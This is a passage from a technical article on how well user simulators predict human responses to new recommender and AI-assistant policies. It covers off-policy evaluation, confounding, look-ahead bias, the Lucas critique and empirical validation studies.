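Statisticians call this a failure of identification, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would be compatible with more than one answer. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, divide the value of a new policy into a part that the log identifies and a part that it doesn't. For a single decision, let $Y$ be the outcome if the system takes a certain action, and let $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ be the probabilities that the new policy and the logging policy take it. The action's contribution to the new policy's value is

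$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\,\pi\,\mathbf{1}\{\pi_0>0\}\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\,\pi\,\mathbf{1}\{\pi_0=0\}\bigr].$$

The log lets us estimate only the left-hand term, which covers situations where the logging policy sometimes took the action. In the news app, that term is the 0.3 expected clicks on the first item. The other nine items contribute 0.9 clicks in the fatigue model and 8.1 in the escalation model.

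Any simulator will still produce a number for those nine items. A neural network's number depends on its design and training, and Khan and colleagues point out that such predictions rest on a strong assumption that nobody can verify. A language model's training text includes many descriptions of people reacting to frightening news, so its predictions may be better than those of a network trained only on the log, but a good match with the log is not evidence that they are better.

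This argument holds only if the new policy creates situations that the logging policy never creates, and researchers have no other knowledge connecting users' responses there to their responses elsewhere. Manipulative policies can easily meet the first condition. For example, the recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained gave left-wing users a run of right-wing articles. A recommender that simply showed people what they were likely to click would be unlikely to do this.

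### Situations that are rare in the log

Suppose instead that the app picks an alarming item 10% of the time at every turn, whatever came before. Runs of alarming items then do occur in the log, but rarely. To see how rarely, divide the probability of a session under the new policy by its probability under the logging policy. The user's part of each probability is the same and cancels, which leaves

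$$\frac{P_\pi(\text{session})}{P_{\pi_0}(\text{session})}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t,u_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid h_t,u_t)}.$$

If the new policy always shows an alarming item, each turn multiplies the density ratio by 1/0.1 = 10, so the ratio is 100,000 after five turns. Every session under the new policy starts with five alarming items, but only one logged session in 100,000 does.

Even a huge error in those sessions is nearly impossible to detect from the log. A simulator could behave exactly like real users until it has seen five alarming items and then do everything wrong. Under the logging policy, the total variation between its sessions and real ones is about 0.00001 if sessions rarely run longer than five items, so the best possible classifier would tell them apart correctly 50.0005% of the time. Under the new policy, the total variation can reach 1.

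Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derived a general limit on this kind of damage. Their motivating case was a model helicopter. Engineers fit a model of its flight to data recorded near a desired path, and a controller built with that model then steers the helicopter somewhere the model is poor. For a user simulator, the user takes the place of the helicopter. Let $J$ be a policy's total cost in the real world, $\hat\pi$ the policy that developers choose with the model, and $\pi'$ any alternative. Then

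$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi')+\epsilon_{\text{plan}}+\frac{c(\hat\pi)+c(\pi')}{2}\,H\,\epsilon_{\text{log}}.$$

$\epsilon_{\text{log}}$ is the model's average error on the recorded data, and $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is how much better $\pi'$ would do than $\hat\pi$ inside the model. $H$ grows with the range of possible costs and with how far ahead they count. The important quantity is $c$, the largest ratio between how often a policy produces a given situation and action and how often the recorded data contain that pair. If $c(\hat\pi)$ is 100,000, an average error of 0.00002 on the log adds $H$ to the limit. Ross and Bagnell constructed cases in which the cost reaches the limit exactly, so no better general guarantee of this form exists. They also note that $c$ has no upper limit when the chosen policy reaches situations that are rare or absent in the data, and training a policy against a simulator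 can push it there, because the simulator's mistakes may look like rewards.

The ratio describes the worst case, though. If a simulator's errors are spread evenly over all histories, its error on the log is a fair estimate of its error under a new policy. But the errors are likely to be concentrated in rare histories, where a model fitted to the log has the least data, so the error on the log can understate the error under a new policy that produces those histories more often.

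Researchers can also estimate a new policy's results without a simulator by using importance sampling, which weights each logged session by its density ratio. In a log of a million sessions, about ten would begin with five alarming items and get a weight of 100,000 each, and the rest would get zero. If half of those ten users were satisfied, the margin of error on the satisfaction rate would be about 31 percentage points. The variance of these estimates can grow exponentially with the number of turns, a problem named in the 2018 paper *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*. According to Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, no method avoids this in general when the number of possible states is large, unless researchers add assumptions. A simulator's predictions may look much steadier than an average of ten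 sessions, but the log still contains only ten relevant sessions, and the extra steadiness comes from assumptions built into the simulator about similar histories.

### Hidden causes

Even a log with plenty of data on every action can mislead if it omits a factor that influenced both the system's choice and the user's response. Statisticians call such a factor an unobserved confounder.

*Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) gives an example with a niche item and a popular one. Fans of the niche item always respond to it and other users never do, while 70% of each group respond to the popular item. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 users are fans, and that the recommender shows 90% of each group the item they are more likely to respond to. The log doesn't record who is a fan.

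| Item | Fans who saw it | Others who saw it | Response rate in the log | Response rate if everyone saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niche | 360 | 60 | 86% | 40% |
| Popular | 40 | 540 | 70% | 70% |

The niche item has a high response rate in the log because the recommender showed it mostly to the item's fans. A simulator that reproduced the logged response rates perfectly would therefore favor showing the item to everyone, which would lower the real response rate to 40%.

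Standard checks on the data don't reveal the problem. One common check is whether the importance weights average one, as they should if researchers have the right probabilities for the logging policy's choices. Jeunen and London prove that if researchers estimate those probabilities by counting how often each item appears, the weights will average one for every new policy, even when a confounder is present. The bias shrinks as the recommender's choices become more random. With these numbers, the popular item looks better once more than about 22% of users get the wrong item, and the bias is gone at 50%.

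Confounding can occur only if the log is incomplete. A company that stores everything its recommender used can avoid it, but outside researchers with a public dataset often can't, and neither can anyone studying conversations in which human staff made some of the choices. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) notes that studies of multi-step decisions often assume there is no confounding without stating that assumption. Researchers generally can't evaluate a new policy from the log unless they assume an explicit limit on how much influence hidden factors could have.

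### Labels taken from the outcome

Developers can also introduce a hidden link between the system and the user when they train the simulator. They often want to simulate a particular kind of user, such as a frustrated traveler booking a flight. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) examines a common way of doing this. A language model labels each complete conversation in the log, for example as "ends up frustrated," and developers train the simulator to write the user's messages given that label. But the traveler may have become frustrated because the logged assistant was unhelpful. Given the same label, the simulated traveler will get frustrated with an excellent assistant too.

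Their purchase example shows the size of the error. A user makes a vague request, and an agent recommends one of two items. Users buy item 1 80% of the time it is recommended, and item 0 20% of the time. The logged agent recommended each item equally often, so half of all sessions ended in a purchase. Developers label those sessions "purchase" and train a simulator with the labels. To simulate a typical user, they give the simulator the "purchase" label half the time, and a simulated user with that label buys whatever the agent recommends. A new agent that always recommends item 1 would therefore sell to 80% of real users but only 50% of simulated ones. An agent that always recommends item 0 would sell to 20% of real users and, again, 50% of simulated ones.

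Tennenholtz and colleagues call this look-ahead bias, because the simulator uses information from the end of the conversation at the beginning. Their theorem gives its exact size for any session $\tau$ and any policy $\pi$:

$$\frac{P^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}(\tau)}{P^{\pi}(\tau)}=\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P_0(z\mid h_t,u_t)}{P_0(z\mid h_t,u_t,a_t)}\right].$$

The average is over the labels $z$ that the annotator might give the session, and $P_0$ is a probability under the logging policy. Each fraction is the probability of the label just before the system acts divided by its probability just after. In the example, the probability of a purchase is 0.5 before the recommendation and 0.8 after the agent recommends item 1, so the factor is 0.625. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.625 gives the simulated rate of 0.5. If the system's actions carry no information about the label, every fraction is one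 and there is no bias.

The new policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bias is present even when the simulator runs with the logging policy. Researchers can therefore find it in the log if they look at the right feature. The overall purchase rate is 50% for both real and simulated users, but item 1 is offered and bought in 40% of logged sessions and only 25% of simulated ones.

The paper's second theorem concerns a change of policy. In a small example, users start with request A or B equally often. With the logged agent, 100% of A requests and 50% of B requests succeed, so two-thirds of the successful sessions start with A. With a stricter agent, 50% of A requests and 10% of B requests succeed, and the share rises to five-sixths. A simulator that learned from the old log what successful users do will therefore start with A too rarely. A researcher could correct this with weights,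 but the variance of those weights after $T$ turns is at least $(1+\eta)^T-1$, where $\eta$ is the smallest variance that any turn adds. In the example, the first turn adds 0.125. If every turn added that much, the variance would be about 2.2 after ten turns and 9.5 after twenty.

Tennenholtz and colleagues overstate the result when they say that testing a new policy guarantees such a minimum at every turn. A policy that differs from the old one only in its final message, for example, might change what the label implies about users at just a few turns. The variance is also that of the correction weights, so it doesn't translate directly into an error in the success rate a developer would get from the simulation.

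They propose three remedies:

- **Use only facts fixed before the conversation.** A user's age, first request or general patience can't depend on what the assistant does later, so they cause no look-ahead bias. But the information has to come from before the conversation. If an annotator infers patience from the complete transcript, a good assistant may make an impatient user look patient.
- **Update the user's state turn by turn.** At each turn the simulator first generates a state, such as the user's mood, from the conversation so far, and then writes the message. Developers can no longer order a frustrated ending, but they can set a starting mood and a rule for how it changes, such as losing patience after repeated misunderstandings.
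- **Describe the assistant to the simulator.** The simulator trains on conversations with several assistants and receives each one's instructions, so that it can learn how a label's meaning depends on the assistant. It then has to generalize to an assistant it has never seen, which the researchers tested on four assistants held out of training.

On WildChat, real conversations averaged 4.31 turns. A simulator trained with a summary of the whole conversation averaged 7.37, and one that updated the user's state turn by turn averaged 4.78. Tennenholtz and colleagues conclude that the turn-by-turn version resolves the distortions, but it corrected conversation length much more than user behavior. Real users refined their requests step by step in 48.4% of conversations, compared with 28.7% for the simulator trained on summaries and 30.2% for the turn-by-turn one. A simulator with no labels, which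 can't have look-ahead bias, reached only 32.3%, so most of that gap must have a cause other than look-ahead bias.

The theory also assumes much of what is in doubt with a new policy. It assumes that the user's response depends only on the visible history, which rules out confounding. The proof that a starting mood and a rule for changing it are safe under any policy also assumes that the simulator is already unbiased. The log provides no support for the second assumption on histories it doesn't contain.

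### Users who respond to the policy itself

So far, we have assumed that the user's response function is the same under every policy. The Lucas critique is an old objection in economics to assumptions of this kind. In the early 1970s, large statistical models of the economy were good at short-term forecasts, and economists also used them to simulate the effects of changes in government policy. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that success in forecasting was no evidence that these simulations were right.

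His best-known example is the link between inflation and output. Sellers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they partly mistake a general rise in prices for greater demand for their own goods. If average inflation has been steady at $m$, sellers expect $m$, and output follows

$$y_t=b\,(\text{inflation}_t-m)+\text{normal output}_t.$$

Data from such a period show a stable relationship between higher inflation and higher output. If $m$ is 2% and $b$ is 0.5, a year of 4% inflation raises output by 1%. From a model that fits these data perfectly, a government might conclude that permanent 4% inflation would raise output by 1% every year. But sellers would come to expect 4%, $m$ would rise to 4%, and the gain would disappear.

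People can also respond differently to the same action depending on the rule behind it. Lucas considered a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. With his figures, a credit that was usually absent for five years and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect of a credit that companies expected to be permanent, because they would rush to buy before it ended. He thought a more realistic model would give a somewhat smaller ratio. Similarly, a shopping app's log of customers who saw one sale a year could be a poor guide to how they'd respond to a sale every week.

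Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, 2024) tested whether people adapt to what they believe about a recommender. They recruited 750 people to use a music player for two five-minute sessions and kept 657 in the analysis. The player chose songs at random for everyone. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing about how it worked. Separately, they told half the participants at the start to expect personal recommendations at the end.

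Participants who heard that likes and dislikes mattered used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who heard that listening time mattered. Those who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds. The same random process chose the songs in every group, so participants' beliefs about the system caused these differences.

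Cen and colleagues give good evidence that participants didn't press the like button simply because the instructions mentioned it. People who were told about listening time rated 3.0 fewer songs than people who were told nothing, although neither group's instructions mentioned likes. The promise of recommendations also changed how often people used player controls that no instructions mentioned. But if people were adapting strategically to get better recommendations, the description of the algorithm should have mattered more to those who expected some, and the researchers found no clear sign of this. Some of the effect may be habit or a wish to be helpful. Whatever the reason, a user simulator with a response function fitted to one group would mispredict another group hearing the same songs.

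The size of such effects outside the laboratory is less clear. About 47% of participants described adapting their behavior on real platforms, for example by withholding a "like" from a song they enjoyed to avoid getting too many similar ones. But this figure is uncertain because ChatGPT classified the answers, and its estimates varied widely between runs. Real platforms also seldom explain their algorithms as plainly as the experiment did, so users' beliefs probably change more slowly there.

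If users learned about a system only by using it, a long enough log would in principle capture their beliefs about it. But logs rarely go back that far, and they don't contain the news story or the friend's warning that changed someone's mind. This matters especially for a manipulative policy, because its effect can depend on users not recognizing the manipulation. A simulator fitted before users recognize it could overestimate the effect for as long as the policy runs.

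### What can justify an extrapolation?

Predictions about new policies are still possible, but they need support from outside the original log. The weakest useful assumption is that outcomes have known limits. A click probability lies between 0 and 1, so in the news app's run of ten alarming items, users will click between 0.3 and 9.3 times on average. Khan and colleagues describe such limits, which economists call Manski bounds. These bounds are safe but often too wide to guide a decision.

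Khan and colleagues get narrower bounds by assuming smoothness, which means that similar situations produce similar outcomes. Suppose researchers rate how alarming the previous item was from 0 to 1, and the log covers ratings up to 0.5, where the click probability is 0.3. If they assume that the probability changes by at most 0.4 per unit of rating, it can change by at most 0.2 between ratings of 0.5 and 1, so it must be between 0.1 and 0.5 at a rating of 1. The ten items would then get between 1.2 and 4.8 clicks. This rules out the escalation model, but only because of the assumed limit of 0.4. Researchers might find from the log that this limit is too low for ratings up to 0.5, but they can't use the log to confirm that it holds above 0.5. If the click probability changes sharply somewhere above 0.5, the assumption is wrong for the ratings that the new policy produces.

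Researchers can also replace the intended policy with one the log can support, using methods described in *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on evaluating policies from logs. For the news app, researchers could test a policy that shows alarming items more often but never consecutively. This would give a sound answer about the milder policy, but it wouldn't show how users would respond to the original one.

When the log does contain some relevant sessions, it helps to assume that users have short memories. If the version of the app that picks alarming items 10% of the time logs 10,000 sessions of five items each, ten such logs would together contain only about one session made up entirely of alarming items. But if the response depends only on the current item and the one before it, researchers can use every pair of consecutive alarming items, of which each log contains about 400. That is enough to easily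 tell a click probability of 0.1 from one of 0.9, and to estimate total clicks over ten alarming items to within about 0.3.

Yin and colleagues show that if a small number of states can summarize the user's situation, and the logging policy visits every state and action that the new policy does, the best methods have a squared error that grows roughly with the square of the number of turns rather than exponentially. If the summary leaves out something important, it adds an error that more data won't remove. For example, users might get hooked only after three alarming items in a row. The app's log would contain only about two cases of an alarming item that followed three others, far too few to reveal the pattern. Manipulation that builds up gradually is therefore the hardest kind to study with a short-memory model.

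Randomized logging deals with hidden causes because a system that chooses by a random draw with recorded probabilities can't base its choices on anything missing from the log. Randomization also gives every sequence of actions some chance of appearing, but it doesn't make long sequences common, as the density ratio of 100,000 shows. It also doesn't reveal what users would do if they believed the system worked differently. Khan and colleagues add that choosing at random among all actions may be too costly or unethical when some of them are harmful.

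Researchers can use logs from several policies to check whether users respond to the policy itself. When the app assigns people to policies at random, similar responses to the same history under each policy are evidence that the response function is stable across those policies. If the responses differ, researchers can model how they change with the policy. This supports predictions for policies between the ones tried. A company that has tested feeds with 5%, 10% and 20% alarming items has good grounds for predicting the effect of 15%, but not of 100%.

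*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj et al., 2026) built one simulator from conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and another from conversations with different assistants in a different period. Having both helps test whether an assistant works with more than one simulator. But if the two simulators behaved differently, it would be hard to say without random assignment whether the assistants, the period or the people were responsible.

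Ross and Bagnell suggest collecting new data as the policy changes. Developers fit a model, use it to choose a policy, run that policy in the real world, add the results to the data, and repeat. Half of the new data comes from the current policy and half from a fixed source chosen to cover useful situations. The guarantee then no longer depends on how far the chosen policy strays from the original data, but it still depends on how well the fixed source covers the policies that developers want to match. Applying this method to a user simulator would require real people to interact with every intermediate policy, including any that had become manipulative.

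The most ambitious approach is to model why people act as they do. Lucas proposed treating people's goals as fixed and working out how their best response changes with the rules. If the goals are right, this can predict responses to a policy that nobody has tried. But it works only for rules that people know and understand, and Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence." If a policy follows no announced pattern, he expected people to learn about it gradually and adjust in ways that a model can't predict. Covert manipulation is unannounced, so it has this problem. A model in which users always choose what is best for them also leaves out the lapses of judgment that manipulation exploits, so researchers would have to measure those lapses in real people and add them to the model.

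## How do simulators fare on policies they were not fitted to?

Once real users have interacted with a new policy, developers can check a simulator's predictions about it. They fit the simulator to data from another policy, run it with the new one, and compare the simulated users with the real ones. Meshi and colleagues call this counterfactual validation. The two policies should serve the same kinds of people, ideally through random assignment, and developers should not use data from the new policy to build or choose the simulator.

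### Why the test needs a no-change baseline

A simulator can look accurate with a new policy simply because people behave much as they did before. It should therefore have to beat a forecast of no change, which takes the average from the old log and needs no simulator. Write $m_A$ for real users' average under the logging policy, $m_B$ for their average under the new policy, and $\hat m_B$ for the simulator's prediction of $m_B$. Then

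$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{|\hat m_B-m_B|}{|m_A-m_B|}.$$

A perfect prediction has a skill of 1, and a prediction no better than "no change" has a skill of 0 or less. Suppose 60% of a shop's customers accept a recommendation from its old assistant and 50% accept one from its new assistant. A simulator that predicts 53% for the new assistant is 3 points off, while the no-change forecast of 60% is 10 points off, so the simulator's skill is 0.7. If the new assistant's actual rate were 59% and the simulator predicted 56%, the simulator would still be 3 points off, but the no-change forecast would be only 1 point off, so the simulator's skill would be −2.

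Researchers should also compare the simulated change with the real one. In the first case, a simulator that predicts 70% for the old assistant and 60% for the new one has a skill of zero, because its prediction for the new assistant is 10 points too high. But it correctly predicts the 10-point drop, which is enough to choose between the assistants.

### Click models on reversed rankings

For a click model, a new policy means a new order of results. Suppose half the users who look at a particular result click it. If everyone looks at the first place in the list but only 40% look at the fourth, moving that result from first to fourth cuts its click rate from 50% to 20%. A model that uses only the result's average click rate from its time in first place would still predict 50%.

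In *Evaluating the Robustness of Click Models to Policy Distributional Shift*, Deffayet, Renders and de Rijke compared such an average-rate model with more elaborate ones. They used simulated test users, so they knew the correct response to every ranking. They trained the models on rankings from a near-perfect search engine, which usually put the most relevant results first, then tested them on the same ten results in reverse order. The table gives each model's perplexity for clicks on individual results. Lower is better, and random guessing scores 2.

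| Click model | Logged rankings | Reversed rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Average click rate only | 1.3025 | 1.3485 |
| Position and relevance (PBM) | 1.3036 | 1.3030 |
| PBM plus the position of the last click (UBM) | 1.2945 | 1.2949 |
| Satisfied users stop (DBN) | 1.2973 | 1.3040 |
| Neural network (NCM) | 1.2948 | 1.3067 |
| Neural network with separate relevance (CACM) | 1.2928 | 1.2934 |
| The test users' true response function | 1.2670 | 1.2611 |

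On the logged rankings, the average-rate model was slightly better than PBM. On the reversed rankings, it was by far the worst model because it did not account for position. NCM dropped from third to fifth, and PBM rose from last to third.

CACM was the best model on both sets of rankings, so choosing the model that best fitted the log would have worked here. But Deffayet and colleagues found that this approach can fail in a wider comparison, which varied the simulated users, the logging policy and the new policy. PBM usually fitted the logged rankings poorly, but it held up better than most of the other models when the log came from a near-perfect search engine and the new rankings were very different. The researchers suggest that simpler models are less likely to learn accidental patterns in the log because they have fewer parameters.

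Checking a model's relevance estimates against human ratings doesn't solve the problem. On data from the South Korean search engine Naver, a method that scored documents only by how often and how prominently the engine had already shown them reached 0.917 on nDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality. No click model exceeded 0.876. The engine already ranked documents well, so copying its order produced a good ranking without modeling user behavior.

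Deffayet, Hager and colleagues (2023), in *An Offline Metric for the Debiasedness of Click Models*, proposed a way to detect this copying. Take documents that human judges rate as equally relevant. If a click model has separated relevance from position, knowing where the old search engine placed one of these documents should not help anyone guess the model's score for it. Write $R$ for the human rating, $R_l$ for the old engine's score and $\tilde R$ for the click model's score. The metric is the conditional mutual information

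$$I(\tilde R;R_l\mid R)=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(\tilde R,R_l,R)\,\|\,P(R)\,P(\tilde R\mid R)\,P(R_l\mid R)\bigr),$$

which is zero if the two scores are independent once the rating is known. To estimate it, the researchers create a second dataset in which documents with the same rating swap their old-engine scores. They then train a classifier to tell the original records from the swapped ones. The better the classifier does, the more the click model has copied from the old engine.

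They prove that, for a broad family of click models, predictions can be unaffected by the logging policy only if this independence holds. Independence doesn't guarantee good predictions, though, because random relevance scores also have it.

The metric was tested on seven click models in 16 combinations of simulated users and policies. Perplexity on the log and nDCG together explained 83% of the variation in how well the models predicted clicks on new rankings, and adding the metric raised this to 96%. These percentages come from regressions fitted separately for each combination using results from the new rankings, so a developer without such results couldn't fit them.

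In a more realistic test, the researchers chose a click model without any data from the new policy. On average, choosing by perplexity alone gave a model whose perplexity on the new rankings was 0.0025 worse than that of the best available model. The best rule without the new metric reduced this gap to 0.0016, and the best rule with it reduced the gap to 0.0009. Used alone, the metric was no better than perplexity. The researchers compared nine rules, so the best rule's advantage may be partly luck.

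### Testing on randomly chosen items

The metric requires human relevance ratings, but Deffayet and colleagues suggest that clicks on fully randomized rankings could replace them. Randomized data also allow a more direct test. KuaiRand, a public dataset from the video app Kuaishou, includes randomly chosen videos that the app inserted among its usual recommendations. Researchers can fit a simulator to users' responses to the usual recommendations and test it on their responses to the random videos.

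Testing a simulator on random exposures can reveal the kind of error in Jeunen and London's example, where a niche item had a response rate of 86% in the log but would have had 40% among random users. A simulator that learned the 86% rate would do well on the ordinary log and badly on the random exposures. The no-change forecast in this test is the item's response rate in the ordinary log, so a useful simulator has to predict how the rate differs among people to whom the recommender would not have shown the item.

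Showing people single random items tests a simulator much less than a whole new policy does, because the ordinary recommender still chooses almost everything they see before and after each random item. If an app fills 1% of its slots at random, only about one slot in a million starts a run of three random videos, so the data contain very few responses to a sustained change in the feed.

### A forecast for YouTube Music

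A company can test a simulator on an entirely new policy by forecasting the results of a launch. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) did this in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* for the page where new YouTube Music users choose artists they like. Users scroll through a list that adapts to their choices and press "Done" when they want to stop.

The simulator has two parts. One generates a person's musical tastes, based on what earlier users played in their first weeks on the service. The other predicts whether that person selects or skips each artist, and when they stop. The researchers fitted the simulator to sessions with an older policy and connected it to the production system. They then ran it with a new policy that prioritized artists whom users seemed likely to select. The table shows the percentage changes from the older policy, with 95% confidence intervals. Impressions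 are the artists users saw before they stopped.

| | Users | Selections | Impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36 (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02 (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| Live experiment | 134,000 | −0.76 (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25 (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17 (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78 (−1.15 to −0.41) |

At face value, the simulator's skill was 0.84 for selections and 0.69 for impressions. But the effects were small, and the intervals for selections include zero both in the simulation and after the launch. Allowing for both margins of error, the simulated change in selections could be anywhere from about 1.7 points too low to 2.1 points too high, a range much wider than the effect. The evidence is better for impressions, which clearly fell in both cases. The launch figures come from a before-and-after comparison, so they measure the launch's effect accurately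 only if nothing else changed users' behavior in the meantime.

The simulation's intervals are narrower than the live experiment's, which Hsu and colleagues count as an advantage, but they account only for the randomness of drawing 200,000 simulated users. Simulating more users would narrow the intervals further without correcting any mistake in the user model, as the researchers acknowledge.

In another test, which was less favorable to the simulator, they compared three versions of a policy that balances popular artists against variety. The simulator ranked the three correctly by number of selections, but a random order would be right one time in six. Its predicted changes in selections were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.55 for a forecast of no change. For impressions, the average errors were 0.67 and 0.29 points, respectively. The real effects were again small compared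 with their margins of error, so these figures don't show that the simulator is bad, but they offer no evidence that it beats a forecast of no change.

A record of successful launches can also make a simulator look better than it is. Hsu and colleagues point out that if the simulator overrates a policy, a live test will reveal the mistake, but if it underrates one, developers may never try that policy on real users. To find such errors, developers would have to test some policies that the simulator rated poorly.

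The researchers say forecasts like theirs can be relied on only if the training data are varied enough and the new policy is not "radically different" from the ones that produced those data. They consider both conditions met at YouTube Music, where the new policy still showed people a list of artists but chose different ones.

### From a good recommender to a bad one

Meshi and colleagues tested a much larger change of policy. In their clothes-shopping study of 897 participants, the system randomly assigned about 80% of the tasks to the helpful recommender and 20% to the bad one. The bad recommender had instructions to subtly misread requests, add irrelevant "fun facts" and return to questions the user had already answered. It also searched the catalog using only part of the information about each item.

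After each conversation, participants reviewed it and reported how they had felt at each turn. With the bad recommender, reports of satisfaction fell from 38% to 23%, and reports of frustration rose from 6% to 16%. Participants also accepted recommendations 10.8% less often, but this drop was not statistically significant.

The researchers rebuilt two of their simulators, one prompted with examples and one fine-tuned, using only human conversations with the helpful recommender. With the bad recommender, both showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. The table gives Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances between the simulators and people who used the bad recommender. The last column is for a fine-tuned simulator that was apparently trained on conversations with both recommenders.

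| Behavior | Prompt only | Examples, helpful only | Fine-tuned, helpful only | Fine-tuned, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 | 0.673 |
| Number of words | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 | 0.217 |
| Stating preferences | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 | 0.443 |
| Accepting recommendations | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 | 0.075 |
| Rejecting recommendations | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 | 0.108 |
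| Greeting or thanking | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.157 |

For comparison, two groups of people who used the helpful recommender differed by at most 0.095 on any of the study's eleven measures. The simulator with examples was closer to people than the prompted one on ten of the eleven, and the fine-tuned one was closer on nine. In Meshi and colleagues' figures, the fine-tuned simulator was closer to people than the one with examples on eight measures, although they write that the one with examples generalized better.

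These results are weaker evidence of adaptation than they seem. The simulators built from human data were also closer to people than the prompted one on most measures with the helpful recommender, so their advantage with the bad one may largely reflect better imitation of shoppers in general. The fine-tuned simulator trained without data from the bad recommender was closer to people on eight measures than the one trained on both, and further away on only one. If the main difficulty had been learning how people react to a bad recommender, training on those reactions should have helped.

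The study doesn't report a no-change baseline, which would be the distance between people who used the helpful recommender and people who used the bad one. That baseline would probably have beaten every simulator on conversation length. Most human conversations ended within three turns, and those with the bad recommender were only slightly shorter, yet the best simulator's distance was 0.436. The baseline would have been easier to beat on satisfaction and frustration, where the two groups differed more.

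Comparing satisfaction is also difficult because simulated users don't feel anything. A language model instead estimated satisfaction and frustration from the transcripts of both simulated and human conversations. For the human conversations, its estimates agreed only weakly with what participants had reported, with a Kendall's tau of 0.165 for satisfaction and 0.168 for frustration. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.165 means that the model put two cases in the same order as the participants about 58% of the time. Human judges who read the transcripts did no better, with taus of 0.155 and 0.12.

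The model agreed with these outside judges (tau of 0.579 for satisfaction) much more than either agreed with the participants. High agreement between judges is therefore not good evidence that they know how the user felt. A simulator could match people on estimated frustration by producing transcripts in which the user seems equally frustrated, even if the estimates miss much of what real users experience.

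### Assistants held out of training

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested simulators with a wider range of assistants. People shopped for footwear with thirteen assistants that had different instructions and styles. The researchers trained simulators on conversations with nine of the assistants and tested the simulators on the other four.

The standard simulator used labels based on complete conversations, which cause look-ahead bias. The fully corrected simulator updated the user's state turn by turn and also read the assistant's instructions. Two partial versions each made only one of these changes. The table compares the simulators on two of the held-out assistants, a verbose "domain expert" and a terse "efficient matchmaker." Refining means narrowing down a request step by step.

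| | Words per turn, verbose | Words per turn, terse | Refining, verbose | Refining, terse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.0 | 11.7 | 31.7% | 41.3% |
| Standard simulator | 8.8 | 25.4 | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| Reads instructions only | 10.5 | 13.2 | 25.0% | 32.6% |
| Turn-by-turn state only | 11.2 | 14.1 | 22.3% | 24.8% |
| Both corrections | 12.1 | 11.8 | 31.2% | 40.9% |

With the terse assistant, the standard simulator wrote more than twice as many words per turn as people did, while the fully corrected one matched people almost exactly. But people wrote nearly the same amount to both assistants. Their average of 12.0 words per turn with the verbose assistant would have predicted their average with the terse one to within 0.3 words. The word counts therefore show that the standard simulator produces a change that people did not show, but they provide little evidence about whether the corrected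 one can predict a real change.

Refining is a better test because people did it 9.6 points more often with the terse assistant. The fully corrected simulator predicted an increase of 9.7 points, the version that only read the instructions predicted 7.6, and the version that only updated its state predicted 2.5. The standard simulator predicted a decrease. This is the study's best evidence that a simulator can anticipate how people will adapt to an unfamiliar assistant. Most of the improvement seems to come from telling the simulator about the assistant.

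The match may be partly luck. The simulator came within half a point of the real users on refining for both assistants, but a second group of real people would typically differ from the first by about 3 points, since the reported margins of error imply only a little over 300 human conversations per assistant. The simulated users also talked to a language model trained to imitate the assistants, so any flaws in that imitation could have affected the results.

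In another experiment, Tennenholtz and colleagues measured how often users became frustrated with each of the four held-out assistants. Among people, the rate ranged from 8.1% to 13.4%. A simulator with the label "ends frustrated" became frustrated in at least 75% of conversations with every assistant. One with average patience and a turn-by-turn state was much closer, at 9.8% to 16.6%, but was too high for all four assistants, with an average error of 2.5 points. Predicting the human average of 10.6% for every assistant would have given an average error of 2.1 points, although nobody could have known that average in advance.

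The researchers also simulated impatient users, who became frustrated in 38.6% of conversations with the verbose assistant but in only 9.8% with an assistant that acknowledged their feelings. The difference is plausible, but the study has no matching group of real impatient people to compare it with. A simulator's accuracy for average users doesn't validate its predictions for an unusual group, even if developers can specify that group in the prompt.

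### Replaying coding sessions with new agents

Programmers' sessions with AI agents are harder to test because two agents can take the same task in very different directions. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulated programmers from 89 recorded sessions. For each session, language models extracted what the programmer wanted, what counted as success, and what had prompted each request. If the real programmer had objected to an agent saving its changes too early, the simulated one would object only if the new agent did the same.

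They tested three abilities:

- **Replication:** At each point in the original session, the simulator wrote the next reply, and a language model rated its similarity to the real reply from 0 to 100. The average was 53.2, compared with 51.3 for a simulator based on Wu and colleagues' SWE-Together benchmark.
- **Robustness:** After the researchers paraphrased the session and merged some messages, the scores were 49.5 and 48.1.
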